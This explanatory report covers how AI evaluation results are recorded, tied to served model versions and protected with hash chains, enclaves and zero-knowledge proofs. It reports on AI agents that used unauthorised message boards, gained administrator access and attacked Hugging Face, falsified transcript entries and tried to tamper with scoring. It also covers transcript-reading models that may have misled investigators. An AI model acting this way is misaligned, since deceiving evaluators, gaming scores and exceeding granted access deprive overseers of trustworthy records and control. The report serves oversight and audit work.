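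Having more records changed how the investigators interpreted the messages. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The term "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages, and they took it to be a stage of a project. On the third visit, with a much larger set, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been one of the main organisers.

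The record is less clear about when people noticed the problem. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the software store hosting the main board. The ExploitGym runs began on 7 July and the attack on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI copied the message board a week later. By then agents could have changed or deleted messages, although METR thinks it unlikely that they did so to any important extent. METR did not examine how well OpenAI had monitored its agents or investigated the attack, because the agreed questions excluded both.

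The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down, so they couldn't test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR believes a full inquiry should cover this and also trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account. METR says that if the company removed any information important to METR's conclusions, this is noted in the text. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

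### Errors in reading transcripts

The leaderboard's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens. Reading them would take one person about 60 years of full-time work, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, although much of the text is probably repetition. Evaluators therefore use language models to search the transcripts.

The precision of such a search is the share of flagged items that are genuine cases, and its recall is the share of genuine cases that it flags. The two studies of agents' logs measured their AI readers against human judgement.

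| Study | AI reader | What it looked for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | GPT-5 | Broken instructions, AssistantBench | 0.87 (49 checked) | Not measured |
| Kapoor and colleagues | GPT-5 | Agents checking their own work, CORE-Bench | 1.00 (31 checked) | Not measured |
| Kapoor and colleagues | GPT-5 | Broken instructions, τ-bench | 0.94 (36 checked) | Not measured |
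| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-5 | Faulty tasks, τ-bench | 0.66 (35 flagged) | 0.92 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Faulty tasks, τ-bench | 0.73 (33 flagged) | 0.96 |

Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure recall because people would have had to search long transcripts for cases the software had missed. Their counts of bad behaviour could therefore be too low. In the later study, GPT-5 found most of the faulty tasks but also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound. Anyone relying on it alone would have thrown out 35 of the 50 tasks. The study's recall figures may be too high, since the researchers started their own checks from the AI readers' results.

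Kirgis and colleagues argue that an AI reader can be useful even if it would make a poor agent, because spotting one kind of behaviour in a transcript is easier than completing a long task. They recommend choosing the standard of proof according to the purpose. Evaluators looking for agents that delete databases need to catch every case, but they can tolerate some false alarms because a person can quickly check a few cases. If they want to correct a score, missed cases and false alarms both matter.

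METR's investigation was much harder than a search for one kind of behaviour, because its AI readers, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, had to piece together a story from more than a thousand transcripts. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case the reader failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR couldn't rule out that the readers were deliberately deceiving it, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model as the readers. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI help. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, ten times the cost of all the runs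 for the leaderboard.

Some disagreements come from different definitions rather than mistakes. METR estimated that at least 20% of the agents it studied had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

Human experts also disagree. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 airline tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also agreed with the Amazon team on 41, so some of its apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Kirgis and colleagues published their verdict on every task, with a short reason for each rejection, so readers who disagree can see which tasks to put back.

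## How a result is tied to the model that people use

A score describes one snapshot of a model in one configuration, even if evaluators have checked every task and read every transcript. A customer who opens a chatbot six months later may reach a different snapshot or configuration under the same name. Before applying the old score to the new conversation, someone has to trace a chain of custody with four links from the tested model to the one the customer is using.

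| Link | What it is | How it can change while the public name stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tested snapshot | The saved version that the evaluators ran | The developer trains the model further and releases a later snapshot |
| Named version | The name in the system card or in a customer's request | The developer points the name at a newer snapshot |
| Served model | The copy that a company's computers run | The host stores the weights less precisely to save memory |
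| Surrounding system | The system prompt, filters, tools and the router that picks a model for each request | The developer rewrites the prompt, retrains a filter or sends more requests to a smaller model |

Someone who audits the software inside a router or a pacemaker can cite its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a hosted AI model has no equivalent hash, because the company assembles the configuration anew for each request. They call a claim about a model "unbound" if nobody can later recover the tested configuration from the model's name. An unbound claim may still be true, but a regulator can't tell whether it applies to the current product.

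Most model updates are routine maintenance, but in April 2025 users noticed that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still held. A more serious case followed that December, when reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States acted, but Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one fixed the problem.

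### Names, aliases and fingerprints

Some model names are aliases, which a developer can move from one snapshot to another. Anthropic's *Models overview* from 2025 describes moving aliases to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A tester who uses the same alias for two tests a week apart may therefore have tested two different models.

An alias and a fixed name can look alike. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" permanently refers to one snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a fixed name never change. The router, the safety classifiers and the software that selects each word can change, and the company acknowledges that such updates occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly. A customer who trusts the company can therefore use a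 fixed name to identify the weights, but not the rest of the system.

For a time, OpenAI also attached a "system fingerprint" to each response, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026. They sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account, so that any variation would come from OpenAI's side. Requests to gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints. Even the name that varied least, a dated snapshot from May 2024, had 37, and the most common of these accounted for only 18.8% of its responses.

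OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what makes a fingerprint change, so many of the 223 fingerprints may reflect hardware differences that don't noticeably affect the answers. The experiment is good evidence that a model name with a date in it doesn't fix the whole configuration, but it tells us little about how much the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer programming interface.

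### What nine developers publish

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) investigated whether an outsider could follow the whole chain with public information. It defines a silent update as a change that affects users without any disclosure linking it to a named version and a date. The August 2026 study covers nine developers that sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. These developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The study also covers seven hosts, which run models for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

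The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change records, model retirement and safety evaluations, plus four more for hosts. One author scored every company using its public documents and ordinary API access, and saved the passage that supported each score. The other author checked this evidence for consistency but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed. When every company scored zero on a question, the two authors searched specifically for counterexamples.

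The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, though the individual answers are more useful than the totals. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, although Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study.

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
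| Documentation of a fixed snapshot that customers can select | 5 |
| A list matching each alias to its current snapshot | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match a served model to its evaluation | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of the companies publish a lot about their tests but very little that identifies the exact model they tested. Anthropic is the partial exception. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. But some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. An outsider must also trust Anthropic that a request for Opus 4.7 reaches the model described in the card, because the company's software sets the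 model name returned with each answer.

Chatbot users know even less than API customers about which model version they are using. The study could compare the chatbot and API of seven developers, and none of them disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using at a given time. Only Mistral listed chatbot changes in its public changelog for software developers. A regulator who sees a chatbot give a dangerous answer therefore can't infer whether the API version would do the same.

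DeepSeek records which models its names have referred to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months, so a test result under that name means little without a date.

Hosts add further differences. Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so a refusal rate measured on one service may not hold on the other. Together AI was the only host to publish the numerical precision at which it runs each model. It runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. AWS Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own API, so someone could have repeated an old test there, though perhaps with different surrounding software.

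The study has some inconsistencies. It says that four of the nine developers document changes in behaviour for each version, but the figure in brackets is three. It calls Cohere the highest-scoring developer, although OpenAI has one more point. Cohere leads only by percentage, because the two chatbot questions didn't apply to it. The study also gives "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of an alias, then correctly explains that names of that generation are fixed. These slips are a reason to be careful with the totals, but they don't affect the count of zero for matching a served model to its evaluation, which a single counterexample would have overturned.

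That zero is a finding about disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall don't claim that any company tested one model and secretly sold another, and they say a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

### The GPT-5 example

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show how records can fail to connect a result to the model people use, even at a company that publishes a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports detailed safety scores for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can select the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced its scores, so an auditor who runs the same test and gets a worse result can't tell whether the model changed or the original score was wrong. The usage policy applies to OpenAI's whole service, so it doesn't identify the version either.

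According to the card, the product also differs from what was tested in other ways. ChatGPT uses a router to choose which model answers, and OpenAI keeps training the router on users' behaviour. When a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller model takes over. Someone with a free account could therefore talk to several models in an afternoon, all under the name GPT-5.

OpenAI also ran its tests for dangerous abilities with verbosity, which affects the length of answers, above the API's "high" setting, and warns that this can change scores. For comparison, it used the latest versions of older models it still sells, so o3's score in this card may differ from the one OpenAI published when it launched o3.

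SecureBio, an outside evaluator, identifies the models it tested more precisely than anyone else in the card. Its results are for a version of gpt-5-thinking dated 13 July and a version without safeguards dated 26 July. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The dates don't prove that the model changed in between, since the date in the API name may only be the launch date. OpenAI could have settled this in one sentence by stating whether the July version and the August snapshot had the same weights.

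### Content hashes at Replicate

Even if a company named the snapshot, customers would still have to rely on the company to serve it. Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, partly solves this problem by identifying each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and request exactly the same files months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies, and they take Replicate as proof that fixed, checkable versions are technically feasible.

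Replicate is good evidence that companies could identify their weights with a hash. It is weaker evidence that they could identify a whole product such as ChatGPT this way. A hash covers only the files that go into it, so a filter running on another machine could change without affecting the hash. The customer also has to trust the host to run the version that the hash identifies, unless the host proves it cryptographically.

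Freezing the whole system would be a mistake. After Amazon reported a jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, and the public was better off because the company could install it quickly. A sensible compromise would be for developers to fix and hash the weights and keep a dated log of changes to the rest of the system.

### Checking a model from its answers

Customers without a hash can try to identify a model from the way it answers. *Token Arena* (2026) sends hosts a fixed set of 1,024 prompts and compares the probabilities of their outputs with those from the developer's own API. A host that scores below 95 out of 100 gets a public label saying that its version is "quantized or modified". (Quantizing means storing the weights less precisely.)

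These methods detect large differences between models more reliably than small ones, such as those from quantization. Ristea and Mavroudis report that LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy from eight questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three methods on quantized versions of three small models, and none reliably detected the 8-bit versions of two of the models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could detect some 4-bit versions, but success depended on the model and the auditor's questions.

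Some newer methods need less data. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses one answer to each of a set of ordinary prompts and calculates how likely the claimed model would be to write that answer. To do this, an auditor needs the claimed model's probabilities, which are easy to get if the model's weights are public and may be impossible to get if they aren't.

A company that knows the auditor's questions could also adjust a changed model to answer them as the old one did. Finding no difference is therefore only weak evidence that the model is the same, though a clear difference is good evidence that something has changed.

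### Two checkpoints called Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) two checkpoints, or saved stages, of Claude Mythos Preview. The institute tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The model failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower".

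In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The institute concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model, even without a new release.

Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good at "The Last Ones" and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would still get at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, and so does a wider comparison by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and placed the stronger version about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found the early version very close to OpenAI's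 GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of that trend.

The shared name confused the public debate. Some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating because Mythos Preview seemed no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that some of the scores these critics relied on came from the early version, while the companies Anthropic invited to use the model from 7 April had the stronger one. In its first post, the institute didn't name the checkpoint it had tested. An official who read that post in April could have underestimated a model that Anthropic's partners were already using.

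### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

A year earlier, Meta had submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The entry reached second place. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison reported the ranking as Maverick's and then corrected himself. He had missed that Meta's announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model Meta had released.

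LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta's entry gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The released version later ranked 32nd.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta didn't add that the result did not apply to the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said it was changing its policies to prevent similar confusion. The case involved an unofficial test and no safety decision, but the same thing could happen with an official one. A record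 can name the tested version accurately and still mislead readers who have no way of knowing whether it is the one on sale.

### Testing a different version on purpose

Developers sometimes have good reason to test a version they don't intend to sell. OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of gpt-5-thinking, which rarely refuses requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide the model's abilities. In SecureBio's tests of biology agents, the version with safeguards refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one task.

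Removing the safeguards doesn't always raise the score. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the helpful-only version got 42.9% and the version with safeguards got 53.7%. The two versions were dated 13 days apart, so the difference may come from changes in the underlying model or from the training that removed the refusals. A developer who wants the model's maximum score should therefore test several versions and act on the highest result, as Anthropic apparently did for some of its Opus 4.7 figures.

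Suppose the hypothetical developer with 50 cyber tasks tests three versions of its model, which solve seven, eight and nine tasks. All three scores are below the threshold of ten, which supports a general release even if none of the three versions is exactly the model that goes on sale. The scores no longer support a release if the developer then trains the model further, because the final version could be stronger than any of the three.

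The highest score also doesn't show how the product will behave. To find out how often customers can get it to help with an attack, the developer has to test the released snapshot with its actual filters and system prompt. A system card should state which version produced each score and whether customers can use that version.

### When a change should void an old result

After a model changes, an old result is still evidence about the configuration that the evaluators tested. How well it applies to the new configuration depends on what changed. New weights could affect almost any result. A new filter could affect a test of resistance to jailbreaks, but not a test of the model's abilities that ran with all filters off. A developer with a complete run record can work out which tests it needs to repeat.

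Existing rules use phrases such as "material change" and "substantial modification", usually without a measurable threshold. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger instead.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves past a set threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model fully again |
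| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The developer changes the system prompt, filters, router, tools or computing allowance | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

They describe their numerical thresholds as illustrations and leave regulators to decide which behaviours matter.

The component trigger seems the most practical because it depends on something the developer did and knows about, but on its own it would sometimes require too little. Suppose the hypothetical developer's model solved nine tasks with a limit of one million tokens per attempt, and the developer later let customers use ten million. The change would require only a log entry, yet it could easily raise the model's score past ten. In AISI's network simulations, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens.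 A component change that could plausibly make a model more capable should therefore lead to a quick retest, followed by a full evaluation if the score has risen.

Developers would probably object to the cost and to being less free to make quick changes. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and reassessing changes. Regulators would still have to keep the list of components short. If developers had to report every server configuration behind OpenAI's hundreds of fingerprints, the important changes would be hard to find.

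A harder objection is that developers can game any threshold. If a company knows which prompts measure drift, it can keep the answers to those prompts steady while the model changes in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but admit that neither would fully solve the problem. They also want legal protection for good-faith testing by outsiders, which some companies' contracts restrict.

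A company could also use many small updates to keep each one below the capability threshold for a full evaluation. If each update can add one solved task without triggering a full evaluation, a model could go from 9 tasks to 14 in five updates. Regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each update with the last fully evaluated version. Developers would need to keep that version's snapshot and run record to make the comparison.

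## How records are protected against alteration and kept confidential

A developer that compares each update with an old run record needs to know that nobody has changed the record. Engineers therefore build tamper-evident records, in which a later change or deletion leaves a mismatch that other people can find. They can't rely on a file's date, because anyone with access can reset it.

### A hash chain with three entries

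These records depend on a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length code. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown transcript from its code, or to find two inputs with the same code.

A log grows as a run proceeds, so the harness can hash each new entry together with the code of the entry before it:

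h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, h_i is the code for entry i, and h_0 is a fixed starting value, usually all zeros. Suppose the log of the hypothetical cyber evaluation has three entries, and someone later changes the second from "solved" to "failed" to bring the total below the threshold. The codes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Code saved during the run | Code recalculated after the edit |
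|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task 1: failed | 4c1 | 4c1 |
| 2 | Task 2: solved | a07 | e92 |
| 3 | Task 3: failed | 5d3 | 81b |

An auditor recalculates the codes in order, starting with entry 1, whose code matches. Entry 2 now gives e92, but the log contains a07, so the auditor knows that the first alteration is at entry 2. If the editor had replaced a07 with e92 to hide the change, the code for entry 3 would no longer match, because it depends on the code for entry 2.

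The editor could then replace that code too. Someone who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate even a very long chain, and the new chain will be consistent. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of the last code, 5d3, which they can do without seeing the log.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes an experimental protocol for records of AI decisions in which an outside witness signs a statement giving the chain's identity, last code and length, and the time. If someone deleted the final entries, the shorter chain would have no internal mismatch, but it would disagree with the witness's statement. Abak doesn't accept a witness as independent just because it has a different signing key, since one person can hold two keys.

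### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

A digital signature shows who vouches for a record. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A thief who copies the private key can sign records too, so verifiers need a way to cancel keys. Under Abak's protocol, a signature made with a cancelled key no longer counts, even on a record dated before the theft, because anyone holding the key could have backdated it.

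An outside timestamp gives better evidence of the date. The developer sends a hash of the record to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. This shows that the record existed by then, but not when it was written. A developer could invent a log in July for a June run and have it stamped that day. Stamps are therefore most useful soon after a run ends, ideally within minutes.

To check one entry against the end of a chain, an auditor may have to process every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much quicker. With four transcripts, A to D, the harness first hashes each one. It then hashes the codes for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results into a single code called the root. To prove that C belongs to the record, the developer supplies C, the code for D and the combined code for A and B. The auditor then recalculates the root and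 compares it with the copy deposited earlier.

Each doubling of the number of transcripts adds one code to the proof. A proof for one of the developer's 250 transcripts would need eight codes. With a million transcripts, it would need about 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With SHA-256, those 20 codes take up 640 bytes. The developer can also show the auditor one transcript without revealing the other 249.

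Short entries need extra protection. If an entry is just "solved" or "failed", anyone with its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing prevents this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes such a value in every entry of the tree.

A public document can cite a protected record without disclosing it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed statement for each piece of software that AI agents have worked on, listing the location and hash of every session log. They work for the software company JFrog and describe a design rather than a system in operation. A system card could similarly print the root hash of the run record beside each score. Readers couldn't open the transcripts, but a regulator who obtained them later could check that the published score came from them.

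### Running the test inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is one way to check that a developer ran the model it named, which hashes can't show. It is a processor with a sealed area, or enclave, whose memory the computer's owner can't read or change. The chip holds a signing key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign a hash of the software loaded into the enclave.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for model evaluations. The developer and the auditor each check the chip's signature to confirm that the enclave is running software they both accept. The developer then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces an overall score, without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the auditor. The chip signs a statement linking this score to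 the hashes of the model, the test software and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

Customers can use the audited model inside another enclave, which checks the model's hash and signs each answer together with the audit score. This would match the served model to its evaluation, which Abraham and Bucknall found was not done at any of the nine developers they examined.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues stored each parameter in 4 bits. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

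If each of the hypothetical developer's 250 attempts used a million tokens, the test would cost about $14,500 at these rates, compared with $300 on the GPU. A company could easily afford that, but one machine would need more than four years to run the test. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the difference in cost to about fivefold. In 2025, however, such enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, and the largest models need more than one.

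The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the fuller version on the GPU. The two versions could also read different amounts of text, so compression may explain only part of the gap. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. This could be a serious problem in a test for dangerous abilities, because the compressed model might stay below a threshold that the full model would cross.

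Everyone involved must trust the maker of the hardware. Song notes that this includes trusting the hardware's signing keys, built-in software and resistance to attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would make a false score harder to produce, but it would also give an attacker more chances to steal the model, since breaking one enclave would be enough.

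### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. In *NanoZK* (2026), the developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a code that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. The auditor then sends a question and receives an answer with a proof. If the proof passes, the answer came from a model with those weights.

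To make such a proof, software turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations. The developer fixes all the intermediate values, for example with a Merkle tree, and then has to pass random checks that combine many equations. If an equation is false, the checks will almost certainly fail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, under standard assumptions.

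South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, first applied general-purpose proofs of this kind to evaluations. Their method required a separate proof for every token. At its speed, proving a million tokens one after another would take 88 years, although many computers could share the work. Later systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes timings for one of these, zkLLM, and Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

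| System | Model tested | Published cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388.3 seconds per proof | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
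| FlashProve, according to Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next, by Song | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450.2 seconds per proof, covering random samples | Yes |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different machines. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, and by default FlashProve checks a single new token after a 1,024-token passage. Sable checks a whole reply, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. All five models have public weights, so the table doesn't show what a proof would require for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

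At Sable's rate, proofs for 250 million tokens would cost about $3,900 and occupy one GPU for 65 days. This estimate is very optimistic for an agent because it treats the transcripts as separate pieces of 4,096 tokens, when each new token may depend on hundreds of thousands of earlier ones.

The model covered by the proof also differs from the one most companies serve. Ordinary AI software rounds its results in ways that vary with the hardware and the number of requests in a batch, so Sable requires a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a text. On a general-knowledge test, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to customers, but would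 lose some accuracy.

Song tries to prove what the ordinary software did by checking random samples of its work. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation every time without necessarily being caught. Stricter settings lower this limit to 10% but need about 6.6 times as many samples. Song is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, so other specialists still need to test its claims.

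Evaluators who have a copy of the model can use a method that needs far fewer resources. *TOPLOC*, by Ong and colleagues, describes how to save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the weights can then run the text through the model again and compare the result with the fingerprint. This could suit a government institute with full access to a model, but it wouldn't help a customer of a closed one.

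### What a valid proof leaves open

Neither technique ensures that the test itself is valid. South and colleagues acknowledge that a certified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Even with a perfect proof, a score on SWE-bench Verified would still be based partly on the faulty problems that OpenAI found. A proof that revealed only the total score would also hide the kind of transcripts METR used to detect cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

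A proof of the model's calculation covers only part of an agent's run. It can show that the model wrote a particular command, but not that the target machine sent the reply in the transcript. Song explicitly excludes the truth of replies from outside tools. The harness and the test machines could also run inside trusted hardware, but that would be much harder than protecting a fixed set of questions.

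A protected record can also be false from the start. Abak notes that someone with a valid key can put a valid signature on a false report. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified entries in their transcripts. If the harness had added those transcripts to a hash chain afterward, the chain would have preserved the false entries.

A chain also can't reveal a run that nobody entered. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate a log's integrity from its completeness, and want auditors to check completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write. For an evaluation, this could be the host's count of requests or the bill for computing time. They also hold that no evidence can establish that a log is "tamper-proof".

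*zkLLMPoT* (2026), on proofs about trained models, warns that a developer who knows the test questions before finalizing the model can train it to do well on them. The developer should therefore deposit a hash of the weights before seeing any questions. The evaluator should deposit a hash of the questions at the same time, so that it can't replace them after seeing the model's answers.

### Keeping test questions from the developer

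A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the auditor, but the developer can still see the auditor's questions. *NanoZK* states that the provider sees the prompt as ordinary text. The same is true of most evaluations today, in which outsiders send their questions to the developer's computers. If the developer saves the questions, they could end up in the training data for its next model and inflate that model's score.

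*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the first year of Britain's AI Security Institute, gives "non-logging guarantees" as an example of how evaluators could protect their tests. The institute also wanted to share enough information for developers to trust its results and fix the problems it found, without revealing its full method. The EU Code's rule against storing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission serves the same purpose as non-logging guarantees. An evaluator usually has to trust such promises because it can't see what happens on the developer's servers. An enclave would offer a technical guarantee, with the drawback described above.

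When the European Commission runs its own tests, Article 2(3) of Regulation 2026/1755 lets it require the developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer could reasonably argue that this covers logs of the questions' text but not, for example, a count of requests that it needs to keep its service running.

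When those logs are off, the Commission or its experts may hold the only full record. Experts must keep the sensitive information they receive confidential, intact and available to the Commission. The Commission assesses their security before appointing them and can dismiss them if it lapses. The experts' duties come close to requiring them to preserve run records, but they apply to information that experts receive through their appointment, and it is unclear whether that includes transcripts they produce themselves.

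There is also a safety risk. OpenAI's transcripts helped METR reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. If an agent escaped during a Commission test, investigators might have only the Commission's own record to work from.

As a possible compromise, the hypothetical developer's server could keep only a hash of the test transcripts. During the test, the server would hash each question and answer together with a secret random value supplied by the Commission, and save only the root of the resulting Merkle tree. If the Commission then reported that the model solved 14 of the 50 cyber tasks, and the developer suspected that someone had altered the transcripts, the developer could check any transcripts the Commission disclosed against the root. The server would still have to handle the text before hashing it, so the Commission would need to inspect the software to make sure that it discarded everything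 except the root.

In a dispute, outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's file on the developer's behalf. If they join that company, or another in the same markets, during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the confidential material. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosing it would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence.

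### Who should keep the full record

Run records can contain sensitive material besides the test questions. The transcripts of a cyber evaluation may include working attacks, and those of a biology evaluation may include instructions that a developer would not let customers see. Some transcripts also contain personal information. The AI Security Institute suggests that evaluators could take prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems, and people often mention their work, health or family in these.

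The institute limits access by dividing its staff into groups of named members, who see only what they need. It uses code names for the main AI companies and for each test of an unreleased model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends similar principles for private evaluators, including access that expires. The report, written for the British security think tank RUSI, had support from Google and drew on 39 experts. The dangers it lists include stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work has ended.

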